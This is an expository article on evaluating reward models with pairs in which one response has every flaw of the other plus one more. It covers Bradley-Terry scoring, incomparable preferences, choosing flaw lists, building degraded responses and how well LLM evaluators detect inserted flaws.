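# Testing reward models only on pairs where one response is strictly worse

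## Reward models, rankings and pairs where one response is strictly worse

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for a better response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses for this score. Developers can train a language model towards responses that score well, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or they can sample several responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which is best-of-N selection. In both cases, the language model that produces the responses is called the policy. Some papers call a reward model a "preference model".

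Errors in a reward model's scores can carry over to the policy trained on them, so developers test reward models before relying on them. The usual test uses pairs of responses, each labeled with which response is better, with no ties allowed. An alternative is to test only on pairs where one response has all the flaws of the other and at least one more, and to leave every other pair unranked. The benefit of this depends on where the scores come from.

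### From comparisons to scores

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out, so developers have annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. Some forms offer five options, including a tie, while others offer eight with no tie. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Automatic checks and other language models can also supply these judgments.

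To turn these verdicts into scores, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If a reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(response 1 beats response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The chance that a judge picks the first response depends only on its score minus the second response's score. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

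Training usually starts from an existing language model, to which developers attach a small output layer that produces the score. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. It is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The training program adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The data doesn't record why the annotator chose a response. If one response was clumsy and the other slightly wrong, the annotator's view of how to weigh clumsiness against error affects training only through which response they picked.

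The standard test uses pairs that the developers kept out of training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, treats this share as an estimate of the probability that the model's order agrees with the reference order on a pair drawn at random from a specified source. A model that gets 720 of 1,000 independent pairs right has an accuracy of 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67.7% to 76.3% from sampling error alone. The result applies only to the source of the pairs, so 72% on mathematics comparisons is no evidence about accuracy on safety comparisons.

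Random guessing scores 50% on a test made of such pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited set of test prompts, lowered this to 25% by comparing one correct response with three incorrect ones and counting a success only when the correct one ranked first. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise and one-in-four accuracy for 24 model configurations, and checks whether the ranking of the four responses stays the same when the prompt is reworded. All these measures treat the reference verdict as correct. Malik and colleagues note that verdicts based on human or model preferences are somewhat subjective, and for most of their prompts they used responses whose correctness they could check.

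### What a full ranking takes for granted

A single score ranks all the responses to a prompt, so for any two, either one scores higher or they tie. This is a total ranking, and decision theorists call the assumption that people's judgements have this form completeness. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that a single overall reward function presupposes completeness and so cannot treat any two options as incomparable. Incomparable options are not the same as equally good ones, but a score can only show either as a tie. The classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern lists completeness among the conditions under which a single number can represent somebody's preferences. RLHF relies on that theorem, but Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course built on the textbook, says that essentially none of its conditions hold for the preferences RLHF works with.

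The Bradley–Terry formula relies on the same assumption. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that applying it to annotators' choices requires assuming that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias, and that the biases follow a particular bell-like distribution. Under these assumptions, annotators disagree because they misperceive the same value in different ways. This leaves out the possibility that two people read both responses accurately but care about different things.

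For many pairs this does no harm, because one response really is better. It causes trouble with mixed pairs, where each response is worse in its own way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a single number cannot represent preferences that are incomplete because a person's values lie on several scales with no common unit. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that an annotator has to pick a winner and cannot report that the two answers are incomparable. The annotator may then pick at random and pick differently next week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices, although the inconsistency comes only from having to pick a winner.

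Annotators often change their minds. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested reward models only on pairs where somebody had called one response much better. Annotators may have changed their minds because the responses were incomparable or nearly equal, or because they weren't paying attention, and the 68% figure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

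Mixed pairs are not rare. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that the more helpful response was also the less harmless one in more than half of the pairs in BeaverTails, a public dataset that labels the two qualities separately.

### Five answers about the sky

A small example shows which comparisons need a weighing of flaws and which do not. The prompt asks why the sky is blue, in under 60 words, for a ten-year-old. A good response might be:

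> Sunlight is made of many colours mixed together. When it hits the air, tiny bits of gas bounce the blue light around much more than the red. So wherever you look in the sky, some blue light is bouncing towards your eyes.

Suppose that only three things can go wrong: jargon (J), running over the length limit (L) and a factual error (F), such as the claim that the sky reflects the sea. This list of three is the flaw list. Five responses have the following flaws:

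- A: none
- B: {J}
- C: {J, F}
- D: {L}
- E: {L, F}

Response A dominates response B if B has every flaw that A has and at least one more. Two responses are incomparable if each has a flaw that the other lacks. This is what economists call Pareto dominance, applied to flaws that are either present or absent. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language models on several rewards at once, applies it to scores instead, so A dominates B if A is no worse on any dimension and better on at least one. A gain on one dimension never makes up for a loss on another, so neither response dominates when each is better on some dimension.

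Five responses make ten pairs.

| Pair | Flaws only the first has | Flaws only the second has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | none | J | A is better |
| A, C | none | J, F | A is better |
| A, D | none | L | A is better |
| A, E | none | L, F | A is better |
| B, C | none | F | B is better |
| D, E | none | F | D is better |
| B, D | J | L | incomparable |
| B, E | J | L, F | incomparable |
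| C, D | J, F | L | incomparable |
| C, E | J | L | incomparable |

Six of the ten pairs are dominance pairs, where one response is strictly worse, and the other four are incomparable. C and E both contain the factual error, so comparing them means weighing jargon in one against length in the other.

B against E is the pair most likely to mislead, because B has fewer flaws (one to E's two) but is not clearly better. A teacher might reasonably prefer E because a ten-year-old will get nothing from B, while E still gets most of the idea across, though it is long and contains a mistake. Another teacher would never give a child a false explanation. Counting flaws gives the second teacher's answer, but only by treating all flaws as equally bad, and that is also a judgment about how much each flaw matters.

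Plenty of work does rank responses by counting the criteria they satisfy. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the true order of a set of responses this way, which on the sky prompt would put B above E, and C level with E. They also found that equally weighted criteria do not count equally in practice, because the AI judge separates good from bad by a wider margin on some criteria than on others, and the wide-margin criteria count for more. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, the scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when this imbalance favoured the response with more satisfied criteria, and 86.44% when it worked against that response. Their algebra implies that the imbalance alone cannot reverse the order of a dominance pair, provided that the judge gives on average at least some credit for each criterion, because the worse response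 satisfies nothing that the better one fails. Only noise in individual scores can still reverse the order.

Another way to force an order is to rank the criteria themselves. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions that the supplied documents can answer. The comparison looks first at whether a response attempts an answer, then at whether the documents support it, then at correctness and finally at completeness, and the first difference decides. That is a sensible way to get labels, but somebody had to choose the sequence. Three editors who applied the same method to the sky prompt could end up like this:

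- Factual error first, then jargon, then length: A, D, B, E, C.
- Length first: A, B, C, D, E.
- Jargon first: A, D, E, B, C.

On each of the four incomparable pairs, at least one editor disagrees with the other two. On the six dominance pairs all three agree.

### The case for using only these pairs

Other editors would reach the same agreement if they each subtracted some positive amount for every flaw: j for jargon, l for length and f for an error. B beats C if j is less than j + f, which is true whatever the amounts are. B beats E only if j is less than l + f, and people may differ about that. The argument also works without subtraction, as long as one more flaw from the list always makes a response worse. That condition can fail when a response runs over the limit because it explains a hard word, since some readers would rather have the extra sentence.

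The proposal is to test a reward model only on dominance pairs and report its dominance accuracy, the share of these pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. The labels don't require weighing one value against another, so people who weigh flaws differently should still accept them if they accept the flaw list. This makes a wrong answer easier to interpret. A reward model that scores E above B may only reflect the first teacher's priorities. If it scores C above B, it has preferred the response with the added error, which is wrong under any weighting that counts errors as flaws.

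Health economics provides direct evidence that people agree on such pairs. Its surveys ask people to choose between options with several listed attributes, and often include one pair where an option is worse on some attributes and better on none, to check whether respondents are choosing sensibly. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* describes a survey that gave each participant eight ordinary choices and one such check. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of students, depending on their profession, chose the worse option. This is encouraging, but these respondents had the attributes listed for them, whereas someone comparing two answers about the sky has to notice the factual error first.

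A test made only of pairs where one response is strictly worse may cover too little. The same economists leave such pairs out of the main part of their surveys because, as *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* explains, a choice without a tradeoff gives no information about tradeoffs. Similarly, a reward model could get every such pair right and still treat a little jargon as worse than any number of errors.

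## Deciding what counts as a flaw and which pairs stay unranked

One response is strictly worse than another only relative to a list of flaws, so the people who write the list decide which pairs a reward model test can use. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that in any comparison, one thing is better than another only in some stated respect, though that respect may be just a list of everything relevant to the choice.

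### Adding and removing flaws

Suppose the editors of the sky test notice that some answers talk down to the child, so they add condescension (K) to the list of flaws. B is condescending and C isn't. B now has {J, K} and C has {J, F}, so the pair has become incomparable and the test can no longer use it. Adding a flaw can also rank two responses that were level. Suppose a sixth response, G, is condescending but has none of the three original flaws. A and G used to have identical flaw sets, but now A dominates G.

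Adding flaws to the list can't make an incomparable pair comparable, because each response will still have a flaw that the other lacks. It also can't reverse the order of a pair in which one response is strictly worse, because the worse response will still have a flaw that the better one lacks.

Removing a flaw from the list is riskier than adding one. If jargon were left off the original list, B would have no flaws and D would still have {L}, so the test would mark a reward model wrong for preferring D, even though a teacher might have good reason to prefer it. A list that is too long loses some usable pairs, while one that is too short produces wrong labels that the test results won't reveal. Testers can guard against wrong labels by also listing qualities they don't intend to test and using a pair only if the better response is no worse on those either.

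### Features that are good in some answers and bad in others

A flaw belongs on the list only if it makes a response worse wherever the test applies it, and many obvious candidates fail this condition. Extra length is a flaw when an answer has a word limit, but it often improves a tutorial. Technical detail, such as the fact that air scatters blue light several times more strongly than red, helps a physics student but confuses a ten-year-old. Hedging weakens an explanation of why the sky is blue, because the physics is settled, but it is appropriate when someone describes a rash in one sentence. Refusing to answer is wrong for the question about the sky but correct when someone asks how to poison a neighbour.

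The remedy is to include the purpose in the definition of each flaw. For example, "too long" becomes "over 60 words", "hedges" becomes "expresses doubt about something settled", and "refuses" becomes "refuses a harmless request". Someone has to write the criterion before a language model can screen proposed flaws against it.

Some flaws matter only when another is present. A confident tone does no harm in a correct answer, but it makes a wrong one worse because the child is less likely to doubt it. If "sounds certain" were listed as a separate flaw, the test would treat a confident correct answer as strictly worse than a hesitant one. If the flaw is instead listed as "states an error with certainty", a hesitant error has one flaw, a confident error has two, and correct answers have neither. Interactions can even make it better to have less of something good. In Chang's example, a life with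 slightly less pleasure may be better if so much pleasure had unbalanced it.

Interactions between flaws are harmless if they only change how much a flaw lowers the score. For example, jargon might lower it by 1 point and an error by 2, but both together by 2.5, since a child who can't follow a sentence won't learn the mistake in it. C still comes below B. Requiring that one more flaw always makes a response worse creates 12 conditions for three flaws, because each flaw can join any of four combinations of the other two. For ten flaws, it creates 5,120 (10 × 2⁹). A longer list of flaws protects against wrong labels, but nobody will check that many conditions by hand. A reasonable compromise is to check only the combinations that appear in the test pairs.

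Flaws also come in degrees. B and C both contain jargon, but if B has five technical terms and C has one, B isn't clearly better. The better response therefore has to be at least as good as the other on every flaw, in degree as well as presence. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that many famous writers have used "not worse" where they needed "at least as good", and that this mistake can rank options in a circle. To see how, suppose that jargon, errors and condescension each come in a mild form, a slightly worse form, and a third form that is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other two.

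| Response | Jargon | Error | Condescension |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | mild | odd | slightly worse |
| Q | slightly worse | mild | odd |
| R | odd | slightly worse | mild |

P has milder jargon than Q and is not worse on the other two flaws, so the "not worse" rule puts P above Q. By the same reasoning, it puts Q above R and R above P, a cycle that no score can reproduce. The "at least as good" rule leaves all three pairs unranked.

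### Ties, incomparable pairs and missing information

Testers may leave a pair unranked because the responses are equally good, as when two flawless answers differ only in using "tiny" or "very small". RewardBench 2 has a separate subset of prompts with several equally correct answers. Testers may also lack information. Someone who doesn't know whether the sky's colour is a reflection of the sea can't rank B and C, but can look it up. With B and D, however, a tester can know everything about both answers and still be unable to rank them, because the flaw list doesn't set how many extra words are as bad as a given amount of jargon. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) makes the same distinctions in statistics. It treats unordered items in a partial order as truly incomparable, rather than as items whose order is unknown, and models ties separately.

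Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) write in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that developers who train models on preferences usually discard the pairs an expert declined to rank, whether the expert was confused or saw a real conflict. They also cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), in which people who were free to defer a choice chose more consistently than people who had to pick. An annotation form could offer separate boxes for "equally good", "each is better in its own way" and "I can't tell", since only the last calls for more research on the pair.

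Recording incomparable pairs as ties leads to a contradiction on the sky prompt. B and D are incomparable, as are D and C, so both pairs would be ties. B would then also tie with C, but B dominates C.

Labelling unranked pairs as ties can distort a reward model's scores. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of three labels: B better than C, B level with D, and D level with C. Suppose also that developers train each "level" pair towards a 50% prediction, a common way to handle ties. The scores with the lowest average Bradley–Terry loss put B about 1.5 points above C, with D halfway between. The reward model then gives B only an 82% chance of beating C, although every label on that pair favoured B. It also gives B a 68% chance of beating D, although no label favoured B over D. Without the two false ties, training would push B's predicted chance of beating C towards 100% and would not constrain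 D's score.

### The small-improvement test

The contradiction above is an instance of a well-known argument that Chang named the small-improvement argument. Suppose X is neither better nor worse than Y, and X⁺ is a slightly improved version of X. If X and Y were equally good, anything better than X would also be better than Y, including X⁺. So if X⁺ is not better than Y, X and Y are not equally good. On the sky prompt, removing the error from C gives B, which is clearly better than C. Yet the flaw list ranks neither C nor B against D, so C and D are not equally good.

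Chang's essay *Hard Choices* illustrates the argument with dessert. Someone finds that lemon sorbet tastes neither better nor worse than apple pie. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. The improvement has to be noticeable, so if one dollop of cream isn't enough, Chang suggests adding another and some cinnamon. The idea is older than its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in work by Leonard Savage from 1954 and an explicit version in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa.

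Testers could run this on annotators by taking two responses they seem unable to rank, B and D, making a small but obvious improvement to B, and asking again. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if B and D had the same value, the improved B would beat D as often as it beats the original B. If it beats the original 90% of the time but D only 55% of the time, a tie can't explain the results. The responses may not be incomparable either, because half the annotators may firmly prefer D and the other half B. Testers need repeated judgments from the same people to distinguish this kind of disagreement from incomparability.

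### Preferences without a complete ranking

Economists have worked out what remains of utility theory without completeness, the assumption that people rank every pair of options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called completeness "very dubious", according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). Aumann (1962) built a parallel theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Aumann thought that all the axioms misdescribe real people, but that completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated, but true if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. A finite list of flaws fits that case, with one function for each flaw.

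The result closest to dominance testing comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which a journal published in 2004. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The preferences must satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness. One of these, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is preferable. Dubra and colleagues prove that there is then a set U of utility functions such that

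x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U,

where u(x) is the expected utility of x. The theorem also needs a continuity condition. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker one can fail when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions, but lotteries over five responses have only four, so the problem doesn't arise here.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests reading such a set as a group of people with complete preferences, where one option ranks above another only if they all agree. On the sky prompt, the group could be all the editors who subtract positive amounts j, l and f for the three flaws, since they all agree on exactly the six dominance pairs. Two editors are enough to give the same result, because the one who put length first and the one who put jargon first agree on those six pairs and disagree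 on the other four.

Narrowing the group lets us rank more pairs. If everyone accepts that an error is worse than running over the limit, then f is greater than l. C therefore loses more points (j + f) than D (l), so D ranks above C. The other three pairs stay unranked. A reward model can't leave them unranked, because it has only one function where the theory uses a set.

### Whether incomparability is only vagueness or ignorance

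Some philosophers deny that these cases show real incomparability. On one view, either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and people don't know which. Chang replies that ignorance is an implausible explanation when someone is judging which of two drinks tastes better to them. Chang also imagines a university committee that studies two candidates' work at length and concludes that neither shows more philosophical talent. Anyone who attributes that conclusion to ignorance has to explain why careful judges keep making the same mistake.

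The argument from taste doesn't apply well to the sky prompt, because what a ten-year-old gets from an answer is partly a factual question. A classroom trial might show that children learn far more from E than from B, and many teachers would then decide between the two. But the trial couldn't settle how much extra learning would make up for one false belief.

Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. It may be neither true nor false that B is better than D, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test cannot distinguish this from incomparability. John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness rules out incomparability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have found many counterexamples to the principle his argument depends on. Chang objects in *Hard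 Choices* that the vagueness account misses what is hard about such choices, because people could reasonably settle a merely indeterminate matter any way they liked.

A tester can leave the pair unranked without settling this dispute. If "better" is vague, there is no definite label to record, and if the tester is ignorant, the correct label exists but the tester doesn't know it. A forced label would be a guess in both cases. The tester's next step does depend on which explanation is right, since research can resolve ignorance and a tighter definition of the flaw can remove some vagueness.

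Chang's own view is that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one named Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that one small change in creativity can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each better sculptor in the series, up to Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being on a par.

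Chang makes an exception for comparisons that follow a rule such as Pareto dominance. If two people's well-being is (10, 9) in one situation and (9, 10) in another, the rule ranks neither situation higher. One more point for the first person turns the second situation into (10, 10), which dominates, so a small change can be enough to rank the pair. A flaw list is a rule of this kind. Calling two responses incomparable in a dominance test therefore means only that the list doesn't rank them, and one may still be obviously better. If D is one word over the limit and C is full of jargon and also wrong, the list leaves the pair unranked, even though almost anyone would choose D.

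### Agreement across criteria and agreement across people

Dominance means that the criteria agree, which is different from every annotator picking the same response. Drago and colleagues note that the mathematics is closely related, with criteria acting as annotators and dominance as a unanimous vote, but in practice one can occur without the other. Everyone may prefer D to C even though D is one word too long and the criteria therefore conflict. The list of criteria may also rank a short answer above a longer one that explains a hard word, while half the annotators disagree.

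Disagreement on dominance pairs is useful to the people who write the list of flaws. If annotators often reject the supposedly better response, either they are missing the flaw or they don't consider it a flaw. A unanimous vote on an incomparable pair shows only that these annotators weigh the flaws in ways that lead to the same choice, and other annotators might choose differently.

Standard training doesn't guarantee either kind of agreement. Drago and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues that reward learning based on the Bradley–Terry formula can go against a preference all the annotators share. A reward model may therefore misrank dominance pairs that everyone who labeled its training data would have ranked correctly.

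### A Bradley–Terry model with an answer for incomparable pairs

The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula can't predict that an annotator will call two responses incomparable. Drago and colleagues propose a version that can, the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response several scores, one for each objective. For a pair of responses, δ is the list of differences between their scores and d is the number of objectives. Each of four possible answers then gets a strength:

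- first response better: half the sum of the differences in δ
- second response better: minus half that sum
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ × √d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

The standard deviation is large when one response is well ahead on some objectives and well behind on others. The numbers α and β set how readily the annotator reports ties and incomparability, and γ sets how strongly conflict counts. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With one objective and no option to report a tie or incomparability, this reduces to the original formula.

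As an illustration, take two objectives, plain wording and length, where each flaw costs 4 points, and set α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.6. The model gives these probabilities, rounded to whole percentages:

| Pair | δ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | (−4, 4) | 3% | 3% | 5% | 89% |
| A and B | (4, 0) | 51% | 1% | 11% | 37% |
| A and a response with both flaws | (4, 4) | 95% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
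| Two flawless responses | (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

The model separates the tie from the conflict between B and D, which a single score cannot do. Its probabilities are less decisive for A and B, the kind of pair that dominance tests rely on, where one response has a single extra flaw. With γ at 1, "incomparable" becomes the most probable answer for that pair, at 65%, although A has no flaws. Drago and colleagues avoid this by capping γ at about 0.71 for two objectives and 0.61 for three. With four or more objectives, no value of γ meets all their conditions, so the model suits only very short flaw lists. It also partly weighs one objective against another. With differences of 20 and −1, it gives the first response a 64% chance of a clear win, where strict dominance would leave the pair unranked.

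Such a model is harder to train than an ordinary reward model. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases can have a convex loss, which would guarantee that any low point found in training is the lowest. Their paper is mainly theoretical, with one illustration in a simple grid world and no tests on language models.

The answers also don't fully identify the objectives. With two objectives, developers can't tell from the comparisons alone which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers. Testers who write a flaw list by hand avoid this problem because they name the objectives before anyone compares the responses.

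## Building pairs by adding a flaw to a good response

The simplest way to get a pair in which one response is strictly worse is to add a flaw to a good response. A tester takes a sound response, picks one flaw from the list, changes as little of the text as possible to introduce it, and records the change. The edited copy, called a degraded response, has all the original's flaws and one more, so the tester knows which is better without asking anyone to compare them.

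The second sentence of response A, the good answer about the sky, is "When it hits the air, tiny bits of gas bounce the blue light around much more than the red." Response B changes this to "When it hits the air, Rayleigh scattering redirects the blue light much more than the red." The edit adds jargon without changing the physics, since Rayleigh scattering is the physicists' name for the same process. The record for this pair would give the flaw (jargon), the place (second sentence), the old and new wording, and the person or program that made the edit. If a reward model later prefers B, the tester can look up exactly what it failed to penalise. *MAWILE* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing language models that grade answers, also attaches a declaration to each kind of edit, stating where it applies, which verdict should follow and what checks the pair needs.

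The starting response doesn't have to be perfect, because both versions share its other flaws. Adding an error to the over-long answer D gives E, and D is still strictly better. The starting response only has to lack the flaw that the tester is adding. If the tester replaces one wrong date with another, the two versions may be equally bad.

### Origins in linguistics, software testing and image research

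A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single linguistic feature, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". According to Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Marvin and Linzen introduced systematic testing of language models on such pairs in 2018. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, then used a program to fill in linguists' templates, producing 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, with each set covering one point of grammar. A language model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because length and word choice also affect probability, the two sentences are equally long and differ in at most one vocabulary item.

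The templates sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the sentences often have implausible meanings and little variety in structure. Both points can be true, because a comparison can isolate grammar and still cover a narrow range of text. The majority of 20 human raters chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs they checked, but individual raters did so only 88.6% of the time, even though the flaw was a single grammatical slip.

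The CheckList method, from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), takes a similar idea from software testing. In its directional expectation test, the tester edits an input in a way that should push the output in a known direction. The researchers added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and checked that sentiment classifiers did not rate the tweets as more positive. Google's commercial product failed on 34.6% of the tweets, and Amazon's on 5.0%. Nobody had to label the original tweets, because the test checked only the effect of the edit. CheckList also has invariance tests, in which the edit should make no difference. When the researchers swapped place names, the Google product's prediction changed 20.8% of the time. A dominance pair is a directional test for a reward model, and harmless edits can serve as controls.

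The closest precedent is a test of software that rates image quality. In *Waterloo Exploration Database*, Ma, Duanmu and colleagues (2017) collected 4,744 clean photographs and damaged each in four ways (two kinds of compression, blur and noise) at five levels of severity, producing 94,880 distorted images. Because that was too many for people to rate, they assumed that quality falls with each level of damage and checked whether the software's scores fell in the same order. They set the levels far enough apart for people to see the difference.

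They also ran two tests across different photographs, which *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) likewise describes as cheaper than collecting human ratings. In one, they looked for a single cut-off score that would separate clean images from damaged ones. In the other, they used more than a billion pairs of images whose quality differed widely according to three trusted measures. CORNIA, the best program that did not see the clean original, ordered 99.5% of the pairs correctly, which left 6.8 million mistakes to study. On an older collection with only 29 original photographs, all 14 programs ordered every pair correctly, so the results could not distinguish between them. A small set of obvious dominance pairs could likewise fail to distinguish between reward models once the models are good enough.

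### Rules, language models and human editors

Rules are the cheapest way to edit a response. They cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can reproduce the edits exactly. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses five: cut sentences from the end, shuffle sentences, alter numbers, remove names and pad the response with repeated sentences. Each has adjustable severity, and the same code works in any of the benchmark's languages because it relies only on spaces, sentence breaks, digits and capital letters. Rules suit flaws that a program can define, such as a wrong figure, a missing required item or a breach of a length limit.

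Rules ignore meaning. Response A contains no numbers, so a rule that alters numbers would return it unchanged. Cutting the last sentence from D might remove its explanation but also bring it under the word limit, which fixes one flaw while adding another. Rules can also make every degraded response shorter than its original, in which case a reward model that simply prefers longer responses will get full marks. Padding some responses helps correct this because it makes the worse response longer.

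A language model can introduce flaws that depend on meaning, such as a plausible factual error, a faulty inference or a condescending tone. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) has a language model rewrite a response so that it clearly breaks the marking criteria but keeps its topic and overall structure. The harness also generates controls that change the wording, layout or length without affecting quality. The main drawback is that people have to check the edits. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4-Turbo insert flaws and explain each one. The model sometimes made a different change from the one requested, or described the right error but left it out of the edited answer. The researchers repeatedly revised their instructions, reviewing a quarter of the output for each kind of flaw, and then read every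 edit.

Human editors are slow and expensive, but they can write flaws that need tact or specialist knowledge. BUMP, a collection of summaries that each contain one factual error inserted by a person, has 889 pairs, while BLiMP, which used templates, has 67,000. BUMP relied on people because it found that errors written by language models differed systematically from human ones.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model pipeline with a human expert as editors. For each of 20 questions, both wrote four versions of an answer with increasing amounts of error. At each level, two evaluators who didn't know which editor had written which version chose the one that better fitted the intended amount of error. They had no clear joint preference in 82.5% of the 80 comparisons, and the average leaned slightly towards the pipeline. But the evaluators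 agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The result supports using language models to add factual errors of this kind, though two evaluators and 20 questions are too few to settle the matter.

Checking by hand can be cheap when the flaw is obvious. The BLiMP raters earned $0.25 for every five judgments, so all 6,700 judgments cost about $335. Checking a factual error in a long technical answer takes far more time and requires knowledge of the subject. A sensible approach is to use rules to add flaws that a program can count and a language model with human review for the rest. People can also write a small set of flaws from scratch to test whether the generated ones give different results.

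### How well evaluators notice inserted flaws

Doddapaneni and colleagues used their edits to test language models that grade other models' answers. Their benchmark, FBI, has 2,400 edited answers to 500 prompts. In 1,884 of them, the edit adds one of 22 kinds of flaw, such as a misspelling, a wrong entity, an ignored formatting instruction or a wrong formula. The other 516 are controls whose edits should not change the score. Some are paraphrases, and others were meant to contain a flaw, but the reviewers decided the edit did no harm.

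The table shows the share of inserted flaws that GPT-4-Turbo missed in 2024 under four grading methods. The last column shows the share of controls on which it correctly left its verdict unchanged.

| Grading method | Long-form writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with an explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Score with written criteria | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
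| Choice between the two answers, with criteria and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Score against the good answer as a reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

Across the models and methods, evaluators missed more than half the flaws on average. Written criteria made GPT-4-Turbo steadier on the controls but also less responsive to real flaws. This may be partly because it was scoring from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to mark down a spelling mistake. Widening the scale to 5 helped slightly.

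The controls also showed that a low rate of missed flaws can be misleading. When Llama-3-70B graded answers against a reference, it gave full marks to at most 5% of the flawed answers in any category, so it missed far fewer flaws than GPT-4-Turbo. But it marked down nearly everything, giving full marks to only 13% of the harmless paraphrases and other controls.

More recent evaluators still miss many inserted flaws, at least in harder material. In *Time to REFLECT*, Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026) tested models on the work of research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. A language model inserted one flaw at a recorded place in each log or report, and two specialists checked every pair. The best evaluator of the agents' reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the original higher in 45.7% of pairs. GPT-5.3-Codex was best on the agents' use of tools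 (54.5%) and on their final reports (47.5%). Claude Opus 4.7 scored the original higher in 19.3%, 53.0% and 35.0% of pairs on the same three tasks. These figures, from May 2026, don't cover later models.

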